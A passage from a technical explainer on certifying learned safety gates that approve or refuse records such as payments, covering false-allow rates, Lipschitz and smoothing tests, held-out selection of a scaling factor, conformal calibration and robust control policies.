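The false-allow rate also depends on where the ratings fall. If they all fell between 0.40 and 0.70, the gate with a learned limit of 0.63 would have a false-allow rate of 0.03/0.13, or 23%, instead of 5.7%. This matters for the measured rates below, because Delattre and colleagues deliberately added records near the limits in many of their tests.

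Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to either rate. On the server-monitoring data, a learned gate classified only 83% of received records correctly, yet with the Lipschitz test it allowed the whole robust-safe set and made no false allows. Its mistakes must all have been on records that the certified gate refused. In another experiment, a smoothed gate over 100 numeric fields was 92% accurate, but 23% of its certified allows were false. The same kind of gate made no false allows with 50 fields or fewer. Delattre and colleagues explain that at 100 fields the small network no longer followed the policy, so the certificates were still valid for the network but the network was a worse gate.

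### Three tests on the same policies

Delattre and colleagues compared three ways to certify learned gates on policies they ran in Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine for rules written as code. The rates are in the order finance, server reliability and operations.

| Test | Robust-safe allow rate | False-allow rate | Time per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 32%, 35%, 37% | 0, 0, 0 | 7–17 ms |
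| Randomized smoothing, 10,000 copies | 32%, 33%, 34% | 0, 0, 0 | 61–132 ms |
| Exact verification of the gate | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0, 0, 0.85% | about 1,700 ms |

With the exact solver, only the position of the gate's boundary matters. On the operations policies, which include a rule that combines several fields, the boundary was slightly too high in places, and about 1 in 118 allows was false.

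The solver and the Lipschitz test certified the same network, so the boundary was misplaced in both cases. The Lipschitz test refused the affected records because their scores were too low, but it also refused 63% of the robust-safe set. Its zero false-allow rate on these policies is therefore partly due to excess margin, as in the example with the score 0.5(0.63 − x).

Randomized smoothing allows a similar share for a different reason. Delattre and colleagues prove that, for an idealized gate with its boundary in the right place, smoothing requires

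m ≥ ε + σΦ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, τ is the probability of "allow" that the test demands, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With their usual σ = 0.10 and τ = 0.90, the extra distance is 0.128, so the total is 0.228. In the example with a limit of 0.60, this gate would allow ratings only up to 0.372. Their measurements fit the formula. The robust-safe records that the smoothed gate allowed were 0.378 from the limit on average, and those it refused were 0.189 away.

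The formula assumes an unlimited number of noisy copies. Under that assumption, raising τ to 0.95 should increase the required distance only to 0.264, but the smoothed gates then allowed nothing on any of the three policy sets. This is because their standard settings use 2,000 copies and divide a 0.1% chance of error among eight label combinations. With these settings, even a unanimous vote proves a probability of only about 0.9955, which falls to 0.947 once the test accounts for a numeric error of 0.10, so no record can reach 0.95. With 10,000 copies, a unanimous vote would be enough to reach it.

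All three tests are much safer than checking only the received record. In a separate benchmark with extra records near the limits, applying the exact policy to the received record gave a false-allow rate of 30%, and applying an ordinary learned gate to it gave 23%. The Lipschitz gate was about as accurate as the ordinary one, at roughly 91%, but it made no false allows and allowed about 65% of the robust-safe set.

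These rates exclude records that no sound gate could allow. On ordinary traffic, the Lipschitz gates cleared only 12–14% of decisions under the Open Policy Agent policies and sent the rest to review.

### Measured rates at different scaling factors

The next table lists the results Delattre and colleagues report for the input scaling factor f. In every row ε is 0.10, and d is the number of categorical fields that may be wrong. The synthetic task uses artificial records and policies.

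| Task | f | d | Robust-safe allow rate | False-allow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1 (inferred) | 1 | 35% | 0 |
| Finance | 3 | 1 | 58.7% | 0 |
| Finance | 6 | 1 | 78.1% | 0 |
| Finance | 4 or more | 2 or more | higher than at f = 3 | above 0 |
| Synthetic | 2 | 1 | not reported | 10% in one of three runs |
| Synthetic | 4 | 1 | 85–88% | 0 |
| Synthetic | 6 | 1 | 96.7% | 0 |
| Server monitoring | 4 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
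| Server monitoring | 6 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

On the finance policies, the robust-safe allow rate appears to more than double between f = 1 and f = 6 with no measured false allows. But the three figures come from different runs, made for different purposes. The preprint also doesn't state the factor for the 35% result. It was presumably 1, because the preprint gives the certified constant as 1 and scaling would have multiplied that constant by f.

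The size of the effect is uncertain because results differ widely between runs. The Lipschitz test allowed 32% of the robust-safe set on finance in the comparison of methods and about 65% across the policy sets in the benchmark. Neither result has a stated factor, and the 65% is higher than the result at f = 3. The experiment that varied d gives better evidence for the direction of the effect. Delattre and colleagues note that factors of 4 or more in that experiment raised the finance allow rate above its value at f = 3.

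In that experiment, however, the finance gate began to make false allows at factors of 4 or more once two labels could be wrong. The researchers therefore used f = 3, the largest factor that produced no false allows at any d from 1 to 3.

On the synthetic task, the smallest factor tried, f = 2, was the one that failed at d = 1. It gave a false-allow rate of 10% on the data used to choose the factor in one of three runs with different random seeds, while f = 6 gave no false allows in any run. So the false-allow rate can be high when f is small, fall to zero as f grows, and rise again when f is large. The range tested is narrow, though, and the researchers chose the largest candidate, 6, on all three tasks, so these results don't show how much larger f could be at d = 1.

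Delattre and colleagues attribute the failure at f = 2 to the coarse resolution described earlier. They don't explain the failures at large f, but one possible cause is the cap on how much labels can change the network's output. Two wrong labels move the label codes by a distance of 2, so they can change the rescaled score by at most 2/f, which is 0.50 at f = 4 and 0.33 at f = 6. The cap would matter only if two labels together changed the policy's limit by more than that. In the researchers' card-transaction policy, one label changes the limit by 0.08, so the cap is unlikely to be the whole explanation if the finance policies are similar.

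Another possibility is that the network fits some combinations of labels poorly. If an allow is safe at d = 1 but false at d = 2, the gate must have overestimated the distance for a combination that differs from the received record in two labels. If such combinations are rare in the training data, the network has few examples to learn their limits from. A larger factor could make this worse, because training then concentrates on fewer records near the boundary.

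### Why one run has 8.2% false allows and others have none

The tables above show false-allow rates of zero for Lipschitz gates, but the gate for card transactions mentioned near the start had a rate of 8.2%. In terms of the derivation, that gate's network fitted its policy so poorly that it overestimated the distance by more than any excess margin could offset. The gates in the other runs were different networks trained on other data, and they may have fitted their policies better or had more excess margin.

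The choice of records also raised the rate, because about 60% of the records in that run looked safe at face value but were not robust-safe. An ordinary sample of the same data contained 636 records that passed both separate checks but failed the joint one, while a sample designed to include such records contained 6,000 of them. The 8.2% run probably used the designed sample.

As a rough calculation, if the gate made about 1,100 allows, as estimated earlier, it allowed at least a quarter of the robust-safe records. On ordinary card traffic, where about 57% of records are robust-safe, the same allow rates would give a false-allow rate of about 4% or less. That is half as high, but the gate would still be unsound.

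Some of the zeros are also weak evidence. One zero for the synthetic task comes from only 24 certified allows, and a gate with a true false-allow rate of 8.2% would make no false allows in a sample that small about 13% of the time. The benchmark zero is stronger evidence because its 95% upper bound is 2.2%. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between that result and 8.2%, so the gates or the records they processed must have differed.

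The preprint doesn't give the scaling factor for the 8.2% run. If it was 1, the network may have misplaced the boundary, as described earlier for small factors. The researchers report that scaling corrected a similar underfit on the server-monitoring data without introducing false allows. Scaling might have done the same for card transactions, though this is a guess.

### Corners that straight lines can't follow

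Even with an exact constant and a perfectly placed boundary, the network's architecture can cause refusals. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) studied piecewise-linear networks, which include every network built from linear layers and ReLU. He calls a certification method complete for a class of functions if, for every decision boundary in the class, the class contains at least one function with that boundary for which the method certifies all the robust points.

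Leino proves that the Lipschitz test is not complete for piecewise-linear networks. The test certifies points where the score is at least Lε, so the edge of the certified region is a level curve of the score, which in a piecewise-linear network consists of straight segments. But the points at distance exactly ε from a sharp corner form an arc, which a finite number of straight segments can't match.

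Without the restriction to flat pieces, the test is complete for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant. The distance to the boundary is one such function, and its level curves bend around corners as required. So the loss comes from the architecture, not from using one constant for all inputs. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) had already proved a related result for finite sets of points. If local constants can certify the points, some other model can certify them with a single global constant.

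Whether corners cause a gate to refuse depends on how its policy combines conditions. If every condition must hold, the distance from a safe record to the nearest violation is the smallest of its distances to the individual limits. This distance is piecewise linear with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a ReLU network can represent the ideal score exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't explain low allow rates on these policies, which are the ones Delattre and colleagues' exact test handles.

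Corners cause refusals when meeting any one of several conditions is enough for approval. Suppose the policy permits a payment if either of two risk ratings is at most 0.60, and both are 0.52. The nearest unsafe record has both ratings just above 0.60, at a distance of √(0.08² + 0.08²), or about 0.113, so the payment is robust-safe at ε = 0.10. But the simplest piecewise-linear score is the larger of the two gaps between a rating and the limit. Here that is 0.08, which is less than ε, so the gate refuses the payment.

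Leino calculated how this loss grows with the number of conditions that meet at a right-angled corner. The simple score refuses every record in the region where the gap to each limit is between 0 and ε. With two conditions, 21% of that region is robust-safe, rising to 48% with three and over 99% with nine. How many allows a gate loses in practice depends on how much traffic falls this close to all the limits at once.

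Extra neurons can reduce the loss by rounding the level curves with many short segments. In Leino's two-dimensional example, two hidden neurons were enough to draw the right boundary. A network with 20 certified more of the points around the corner, but it took 200 to certify nearly all of them. The smaller networks also tended to learn a blunter corner than the true one. In a gate, this would misplace the boundary, so too few neurons could cause false allows as well as refusals.

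Leino suggests designing smooth activation functions to replace ReLU and similar ones. He also points out that randomized smoothing doesn't have this limitation, because averaging over noise rounds off the corners.

### Coverage and risk

For decades, researchers have studied how classifiers balance answering and refusing, under the name selective classification. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define coverage as the share of inputs that the classifier answers and selective risk as its error rate on those inputs. Changing the score required for an answer changes both, and plotting one against the other gives a risk–coverage curve.

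For a gate, coverage is the share of all records that it allows. Selective risk is the false-allow rate, provided that an allow counts as an error whenever some fault within the budget makes it unsafe. Let p be the share of records that are robust-safe, r the robust-safe allow rate, c the coverage and q the false-allow rate. The gate's correct allows make up p·r of all traffic, and also c(1 − q), so

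q = 1 − p·r/c.

For gate A in the first table of false-allow rates, p is 0.40, r is 0.50 and c is 0.206, which gives q = 2.9%.

The formula also gives the best possible curve. An ideal gate allows every robust-safe record before any other, so its false-allow rate is zero until coverage reaches p and then rises as 1 − p/c. For the card transactions, p is about 57%, so a company that allowed 70% of them would have a false-allow rate of 19% even with an ideal gate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the ideal for ordinary classifiers with a curve of the same shape, using the classifier's overall accuracy in place of p.

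Real classifiers have a more gradual curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured one for a CIFAR-10 network that was about 94% accurate when it answered every time. On test images not used to choose the thresholds, its error rate was 5.7% at 98% coverage, 1.5% at 85% and 0.9% at 79%.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the usual pattern, in which rejecting more inputs lowers both risk and coverage. The pattern holds only if unsafe inputs tend to have the lowest scores. Gates A and B both allow 6 unsafe records, but A allows 200 safe ones and B allows 20. If B were gate A with a higher required score, the stricter threshold would have raised the false-allow rate from 2.9% to 23%. This could happen if the network had badly misplaced the limit for one rare source and gave that source's unsafe records high scores.

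Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between a real curve and the ideal one to several sources, including unpredictable labels, a model too limited for the task, and scores that put inputs in the wrong order. They show that rescaling scores after training does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes the order.

Multiplying the constant by κ also leaves the order unchanged and only moves the gate along its curve. Retraining with a new f produces a different network and therefore a new curve, which may be better or worse.

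A certified gate can use only part of its curve, because a required score below Lε gives up the guarantee for the full budget. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that researchers should compare selective classifiers across many thresholds instead of at one fixed threshold. That makes sense for comparing methods in general, but for a certified gate, an average across thresholds would include those below Lε, which the gate can't use.

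Ordering matters most when there is no written policy to learn. Delattre and colleagues tested this case by using the fraud labels in the card-transaction data as the policy. Their network separated fraud from legitimate payments only moderately well. Given one payment of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 72% of the time. With the Lipschitz test, the gate allowed 72% of legitimate payments, but errors within the budget let 41% of the fraud through. A smoothed gate allowed only 40% of legitimate payments and let through 4.4% of the fraud. (These are shares of all fraud, not false-allow rates. If 2% of payments were fraudulent, letting 41% of the fraud through would make about 1.1% of the Lipschitz gate's allows fraudulent.)

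They also compared gates at equal coverage. A certified gate that cleared 37% of payments let through 4.4% of the fraud under errors within the budget. An uncertified gate, with its threshold raised until it also cleared 37%, let through 53%.

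## How should the factor be chosen on held-out data?

A designer who trains gates with several values of f will want the one with the largest allowed region and no false allows. If the designer tests every gate on one set of records and picks the largest factor with no false allows, the false-allow rate of zero on those records is weak evidence that the chosen gate is safe. The rule accepts only factors with an observed rate of zero, so the reported rate would be zero even if the gate were very unsafe.

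Luck plays a large part when samples are small. As in the earlier example of a relaxed test, a gate with a true false-allow rate of 1% has a 37% chance of showing no false allows in a sample of 100. Each further factor gives luck another chance. In this invented example, the designer tests four factors on 100 certified allows each:

| f | True false-allow rate | Chance of seeing no false allows |
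|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 1% | 37% |
| 6 | 3% | 5% |

If the results for different factors are independent, the designer chooses f = 6 about 5% of the time and f = 4 about 35% of the time. The chosen gate is therefore unsound in about 40% of cases, and the reported rate is zero in all of them. Testing the gates on the same records makes their results correlated, but the chance of an unsound choice can't fall below 37%, because the designer chooses f = 4 or a larger factor whenever f = 4 passes.

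Testing the factor on a second set of records, not used to choose it, removes this bias. If the designer chose f = 4, another 100 certified allows will contain at least one false allow 63% of the time. The second set may still contain no false allows by chance, but the designer can calculate how likely that is from the number of allows.

### Undisclosed tuning in certified training

Researchers who train networks for certification face the same temptation, because their methods have settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that most publications don't disclose how these settings were tuned. Readers therefore can't tell whether a reported accuracy was measured on data already used for tuning.

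Unequal tuning can also distort comparisons between methods. The benchmark *CTBENCH* (2024) gave older methods a fair training schedule and well-tuned settings, and the claimed advantage of recent methods dropped significantly.

Some researchers tune on separate data. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) used a random validation set for tuning. In one experiment, the researchers trained with five random seeds, ruled out any setting that showed strong signs of catastrophic overfitting (a sudden loss of robustness during training), and chose the most robust of the remaining settings. A designer can choose f the same way, by ruling out factors that cause false allows and then choosing the remaining factor that allows the most.

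Selection bias can affect even a single certificate. Randomized smoothing with several classes needs bounds on the probabilities of the two leading classes, which it estimates from votes. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, report that earlier methods divided the permitted chance of error incorrectly. Dividing it by two would be valid if the two classes were chosen in advance, but the votes determine which two lead. The safe divisor is the total number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet, but such a large divisor loosens the bounds. Their method reduces this effect by using one set of noisy samples to sort the classes into a few groups and a fresh set to compute the bounds.

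### The split check for the scaling factor

In *CAGE*, Delattre and colleagues tested whether their zeros came from choosing f after seeing the results. Their check had four steps:

1. Train gates with f = 2, 3, 4 and 6.
2. Divide the held-out records into a selection half and an evaluation half.
3. On the selection half, find the largest factor with no false allows.
4. Report the false-allow rate and robust-safe allow rate of that gate on the evaluation half.

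They ran this protocol with three random seeds on both the synthetic task and the finance policies, and also ran it on the server-monitoring data. Every run selected f = 6, and there were no false allows in any evaluation half.

The protocol is right, but the selection step made no difference in these runs. On the synthetic task, the rule rejected f = 2 in one run, which the preprint describes as a real effect. The rejection couldn't change the outcome, because the rule takes the largest factor that passes and f = 6 passed. Always taking the largest candidate, without looking at any data, would have led to the same choices. There was therefore little selection bias to remove, and the evaluation zeros are about as informative as they would be for a factor fixed in advance. The runs don't show that the rule would stop a designer from choosing too large a factor, because no candidate was too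 large for the selection half. They also leave the upper limit for f unknown.

A factor chosen at one fault budget d may be unsound at a larger one. Delattre and colleagues don't state d for the split check on the synthetic and finance tasks, but they probably used d = 1, their standard setting. They report that f = 6 was also sound at d = 2 on the server-monitoring data, but on the finance policies, factors of 4 or more caused false allows once two labels could be wrong. A company that chose f = 6 at d = 1 and later adopted d = 2 to guard against attackers would lose soundness, even though it had selected the factor correctly.

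For the experiment that varied d, the researchers chose the largest factor f that gave no false allows at any d, which was 3 for finance and 4 for the synthetic task. They cite the split check in support of this choice, but that check evaluated f = 6, probably at d = 1. It therefore doesn't independently test whether f = 3 or 4 avoids false allows with two or three wrong labels. The absence of false allows in those cases may still be partly a result of selecting factors that had none.

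### What does a zero prove?

If a gate's true false-allow rate is q, the chance of seeing no false allows among n certified allows is (1 − q)ⁿ. Observing none rules out, at 95% confidence, any q for which this chance is below 5%. For n = 24, that means rates above 11.7%.

Delattre and colleagues audited 91 of their zeros with the Wilson interval, which is slightly stricter. With no errors in n trials, its 95% upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84). It is stricter because it is two-sided, so it allows only about a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above the upper limit.

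| Result | What the researchers counted | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | certified allows under a European payment rule | 32.4% |
| 0 of 24 | certified allows on the synthetic task | 13.8% |
| 0 of 300 | attack episodes | 1.3% |
| 0 of 17,200 | records already unsafe as received | 0.02% |

Only the top two rows give an upper limit on a false-allow rate. The 1.3% is a limit on unsafe actions per attack episode. The 0.02% is a limit on the share of unsafe records that are allowed, which can be tiny even when a gate's allows are often false. The audit gives the denominator for each zero, which a reader needs to compute a limit. But the published results omit the number of certified allows in the evaluation halves of the split check, so a reader can't compute a limit for those.

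A designer can instead start with a target rate and calculate the number of allows required. The right-hand column applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of factors tested.

| Target false-allow rate | Allows needed for one factor, none false | Allows needed for each of four factors, none false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 86 |
| 2% | 149 | 217 |
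| 1% | 299 | 437 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,380 |

The number of allows required per candidate grows slowly with the number of candidates. Kaulen and colleagues note that the grid searches in *CTBENCH* needed up to 250 evaluations. Correcting for 250 candidates at a 1% target requires 848 allows per candidate, slightly less than twice the number for four candidates. This matters because they also found that settings interact in complicated ways, so a designer may have to vary f together with other training settings and test many combinations.

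These figures count only certified allows, so the held-out set must be larger. A Lipschitz gate that clears 13% of ordinary traffic needs about 2,300 records to produce 299 allows. Each allow must also be checked against the policy over the whole fault budget. If the policy exists as code, the exact test does this almost instantly. If it exists only as human judgment, a reviewer has to consider the worst plausible version of every allowed record, which could take a long time for 299 allows.

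A gate also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. If its true false-allow rate is 0.5%, half the 1% target, it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 allows with none false. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A designer who can collect 473 allows may accept one false allow and still conclude that the rate is below 1%. A gate with a true rate of 0.1% then has a 92% chance of passing.

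All these calculations assume that the allows are independent and come from the same kind of traffic the gate will handle. Three hundred allows from ten payment cards are much weaker evidence than the same number from 300 cards, because records for one card resemble each other. A test set with extra records near the policy's limits helps find failures, but its false-allow rate isn't an estimate of the rate on ordinary traffic.

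### Testing every factor with one guarantee

A designer can also test all the candidate factors on the same records and still have a valid guarantee for whichever one wins. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general method for doing this. Applied to f, it works as follows:

1. Fix the candidate factors, a target rate α and a permitted chance of error δ before looking at the data.
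2. For each factor, set up the hypothesis that its true false-allow rate exceeds α.
3. Compute a p-value, which limits the chance of seeing results at least this good if the hypothesis were true.
4. Keep the factors whose p-values pass a test that limits the chance of any mistaken acceptance to δ. With the Bonferroni correction for N factors, a p-value passes if it is at most δ/N.
5. Choose any of the factors that remain.

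With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining factor has a true rate of at most α. The designer can therefore compare them on the same records and choose the one with the highest robust-safe allow rate without weakening the guarantee. If none remains, the method returns no factor.

For false allows, a suitable p-value is the probability of seeing no more false allows among n allows than the designer observed, if the true false-allow rate were α. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) uses this binomial p-value to calibrate sets of language-model outputs. In the following invented results, α is 1% and δ is 5%, so each factor needs a p-value of at most 0.0125.

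| f | Certified allows | False allows | Observed rate | p-value | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 6 | 1.2% | 0.76 | no |
| 3 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | yes |
| 4 | 700 | 1 | 0.14% | 0.007 | yes |
| 6 | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.098 | no |

The designer would choose f = 4, because it correctly allows 99 more records than f = 3. Taking the largest factor with no false allows would have given f = 3, which does not allow those records. Requiring only an observed false-allow rate below 1% would have given f = 6, for which the evidence is too weak.

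At low target rates, the number of allows needed depends heavily on the formula for the p-value. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) lists the Hoeffding p-value, exp(−2n(α − observed rate)²), as one option, valid for any loss between 0 and 1. With a 1% target and no false allows, the Hoeffding p-value needs 14,979 allows to reach 0.05, while the binomial p-value needs 299. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a combined formula, Hoeffding–Bentkus, which equals the binomial value when there are no false allows.

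Fixed-sequence testing avoids the Bonferroni correction. The designer tests the candidates in an order chosen in advance, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies this method to lists of recommendations, starting with short lists that almost certainly meet the target and lengthening them until the test fails.

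A gate's required score has a similar natural order, from very strict down to Lε, but the factor f has no such order because both small and large factors can cause false allows. In the example above, a sequence that starts from either end of the grid fails its first test and returns nothing, even though f = 3 and f = 4 would both pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points and divide δ among them.

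Another solution is to use separate data to choose the order in which factors are tested. The 2022 paper on Pareto Testing uses part of the data to find the settings with the best trade-offs, then tests them in sequence on the rest. If the designer tests only the most promising factor, this is the same as selecting the factor on one set and evaluating it on another, but with a statistical test instead of just a check for zero false allows.

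### Conformal risk control needs a monotone loss

Conformal risk control is a simpler calibration method, but it assumes that a stricter setting never increases the loss on any record. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) restates the method's rule, which chooses the least strict setting whose total loss on n calibration records is at most α(n + 1) − 1, where each record's loss is between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next record.

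This method works for the required score of a gate that is already trained. The loss is 1 for a false allow and 0 otherwise. Raising the required score can only turn allows into refusals, so it never increases the loss. With 999 calibration records and α = 1%, the designer can lower the required score as long as those records produce at most 9 false allows, but not below Lε, because the certificate would then fail.

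But this loss counts false allows as a share of all records. If the gate allows 13% of records and 1% of all records are false allows, then 7.7% of its allows are false. To limit the false-allow rate, meaning the share of allows that are false, Angelopoulos uses a loss of 0 for a correct allow, α for a refusal and 1 for a false allow. The average loss is at most α exactly when the false-allow rate is at most α. This loss isn't monotone, because raising the required score can turn a correct allow into a refusal and increase the loss from 0 to α. He warns that the original rule can fail arbitrarily badly for such losses.

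His extension replaces monotonicity with stability, which means that removing one calibration record changes the average loss very little. The expected false-allow rate exceeds α by at most about 2(1 − α)K/n. Here K is the largest number of places that removing one record can move the chosen threshold in the ranked list of scores, averaged over calibration sets. With α = 1%, n = 10,000 records and K = 20, the excess is at most about 0.4 percentage points. K tends to be small when the network ranks safe records above unsafe ones reasonably well.

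Changing f is harder because each factor gives a different network. A record could be a false allow at f = 2, a refusal at f = 4 and a false allow again at f = 6. Angelopoulos also gives a bound for arbitrary losses on a finite grid, but it is loose. With four factors plus the option of refusing everything, the expected share of false allows among all records can exceed the target by up to 6.4 percentage points with 1,000 calibration records, and by up to 0.7 points with 100,000. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also derives finite-sample limits on this excess for bounded losses.

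Conformal risk control limits the risk averaged over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so a particular set can still produce a gate whose risk exceeds the target. *Learn then Test* limits the chance of that happening. It is the better method for choosing f, because a company that chooses the factor once and then relies on it needs the second guarantee, and because the method doesn't assume a monotone rate.

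### Capping the share of unsafe records allowed

Neyman–Pearson classification caps the rate of the more serious of two kinds of error and then minimizes the rate of the other. For a gate, the designer would cap the share of unsafe records that the gate allows and then allow as many safe records as possible within that cap.

To set a threshold this way, the designer takes n records that are unsafe for some error in the budget and were not used in training, and uses their highest score as the required score. The gate would still allow more than 1% of unsafe records only if all n sampled records fell outside the top 1% of unsafe records' scores, which has a probability of at most 0.99ⁿ. So 299 unsafe records are enough for 95% confidence. With 473, the designer can use the second-highest score instead, which usually gives a larger allowed region. If the resulting threshold is below Lε, the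 gate must use Lε, because the certificate depends on it.

The method works on one trained network at a time, so it makes no assumption about how risk changes with f. A designer comparing four factors would need 437 unsafe records instead of 299. However, the method caps the share of unsafe records that are allowed, while someone who has to trust the allows needs a limit on the share of allows that are false. Gate B in the first table of error rates allows only 1% of unsafe records, but 23% of its allows are false because it allows so few safe records.

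### Lipschitz bounds in conformal prediction

Some researchers have combined Lipschitz bounds with conformal calibration, but for a different output, a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction builds this set to contain the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It uses calibration data to set a threshold and includes every answer that scores above it. An input error can lower the correct answer's score below the threshold, so that the set no longer includes it.

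If the network has a known Lipschitz constant L, an input error of size at most ε can lower the score by at most Lε, so lowering the threshold by Lε keeps the correct answer in the set despite any such error. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) combines conformal prediction with networks that have a built-in Lipschitz bound.

A gate could use such sets by allowing a payment only when "safe" is the single answer in the set. With 95% coverage, at most 5% of all records would be unsafe payments that the gate allowed. Like ordinary conformal risk control, this limits unsafe allows as a share of all records rather than as a share of allows. If the gate allows 13% of traffic, up to 38% of its allows could be unsafe under the 5% limit, so the designer would need much higher coverage.

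### A procedure for choosing f

The steps below use a selection set to choose one network and an evaluation set to test it. The numbers are for a target false-allow rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

1. **Fix the plan.** Before training, write down ε, d, the target rate, the candidate factors and any other settings that will vary. The grid should include f = 1 and values that seem too large.
2. **Split the data.** Divide the records into training, selection and evaluation sets, and keep all records for one card or customer in the same set. The selection set can contain extra records near the limits and rare combinations of labels, because they help to reveal failures. The evaluation set should match ordinary traffic and be large enough to produce at least 299 certified allows.
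3. **Train.** Train gates at every factor with several random seeds, multiply each certified constant by its factor, and save the networks.
4. **Select.** On the selection set, compare each certified allow with the policy over the whole fault budget. Discard networks with false allows and take the one with the highest robust-safe allow rate. If it has the largest factor in the grid, add larger factors and repeat the training and selection.
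5. **Evaluate once.** Run the chosen network on the evaluation set. Report the number of certified allows, the number of false ones, the upper limit on the false-allow rate and the robust-safe allow rate.
6. **Repeat after any change.** A new policy, a larger ε or d, different units or a retrained network all require a new selection and fresh evaluation data.

The designer can extend the grid in step 4 without biasing the result, because the evaluation set is still unused. If the chosen network fails in step 5, trying the runner-up biases the result, because the designer is then selecting on the evaluation set. A designer who wants a second attempt can plan for it in advance with a Bonferroni correction for two tests, which raises the number of allows required in each test from 299 to 368.

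In Step 4, the factor is chosen by the robust-safe allow rate, while Delattre and colleagues choose the largest factor. The two rules agree if the allow rate always rises with f, but this isn't mathematically guaranteed. Kaulen and colleagues recommend showing the whole trade-off instead of a single setting, which a designer can do by plotting both rates for every network on the selection set. The plot shows whether the chosen factor is close to one that fails.

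The evaluation covers a particular trained network, not the factor, which is why step 3 includes saving the networks. Retraining with the same f and a different seed gives different weights and may misplace the limit, as happened in one of three runs at f = 2 on the synthetic task. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines this variation in ten image networks per dataset, trained with different seeds, stopped at the same test accuracy, and checked on 100 inputs with a formal verifier. As the title indicates, certified robustness varied greatly despite the matched accuracy.

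Testing three seeds gives little evidence about a training recipe. If one third of all training runs produced an unsound gate, three runs would all be sound about 30% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of runs fail would take 29 sound runs in a row. It is usually easier to evaluate the exact network that the company will deploy and treat every retrained version as a new gate.

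## Does the guarantee last when decisions are repeated?

The evaluation above tests a gate on separate records, but a deployed gate makes decisions one after another, and an allowed action can change later records. Suppose a customer has a daily limit of $5,000 and an agent proposes ten payments of $900. A gate that checks each amount separately may allow all ten. If the record includes a running total, the gate can compare it with the limit, but errors in the total can add up. If each payment adds an error of up to 0.01 in normalized units, the total may be wrong by 0.10 after ten payments, which is all the error that an ε of 0.10 allows. Delattre and colleagues certify only single decisions, so their guarantee does not cover errors that accumulate across steps.

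Sequences are the usual case in robotics, where a control policy reads the current state and picks an action at every step.

### Choosing an action when refusal isn't possible

Unlike a payment gate, which can refuse a payment, a moving robot always has to take some action. Many control policies estimate a value for each action on a fixed list, meaning the total future reward expected from it, and choose the action with the highest value. If each value separately has Lipschitz constant L, the choice is stable when the highest value exceeds the second highest by more than 2Lε, for the same reason as with a classifier's top two scores. With L = 2 and ε = 0.10, the gap must be more than 0.40.

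Even when the lead is smaller, choosing the action with the highest estimated value loses at most 2Lε compared with the best action for the true state. The input error can make the best action look worse than it is, and the chosen action look better than it is, by at most Lε each.

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) describe a different way to choose actions in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, CARRL, computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's value over all states within the error budget, then takes the action with the highest lower bound. If driving straight has a value of 1.0 that could be as low as 0.2, and swerving has a value of 0.8 that could be as low as 0.6, CARRL swerves. A single Lipschitz constant could never change the choice in this way, because subtracting the same Lε from both values keeps them in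 the same order. CARRL instead bounds each action separately by tracing the range of possible inputs through the network, allowing a different error size for each input.

CARRL also certifies how much worse its choice could be than the best action for the true state. This limit is the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one. If the upper bounds are 1.3 for driving straight and 0.9 for swerving, and swerving has a lower bound of 0.6, then swerving is at most 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7 worse. The researchers report that CARRL recovered much of the performance lost to corrupted readings in simulated pedestrian avoidance and a pole-balancing task.

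Everett and colleagues assume that the network has learned the correct values, and the certificate depends on this assumption. The certificate covers only the loss from one choice, but a control policy with faulty readings can lose reward at every step. If each choice loses at most 0.05 and future rewards count for 1% less with each step, the loss over the whole run can be up to 0.05/0.01 = 5. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) proves a related result for control policies trained to imitate an expert. It links a policy's Lipschitz constant to the reward the policy can lose over an unlimited run when the errors are small enough.

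Repetition affects the choice of ε too. For Gaussian sensor noise, Everett and colleagues suggest an ε of two standard deviations, which covers about 95.4% of readings. But if the errors are independent, the chance that 100 readings all stay within ε is about 1%. For a 95% chance that all 100 do, ε has to be about 3.5 standard deviations.

### Limiting how far an action can move

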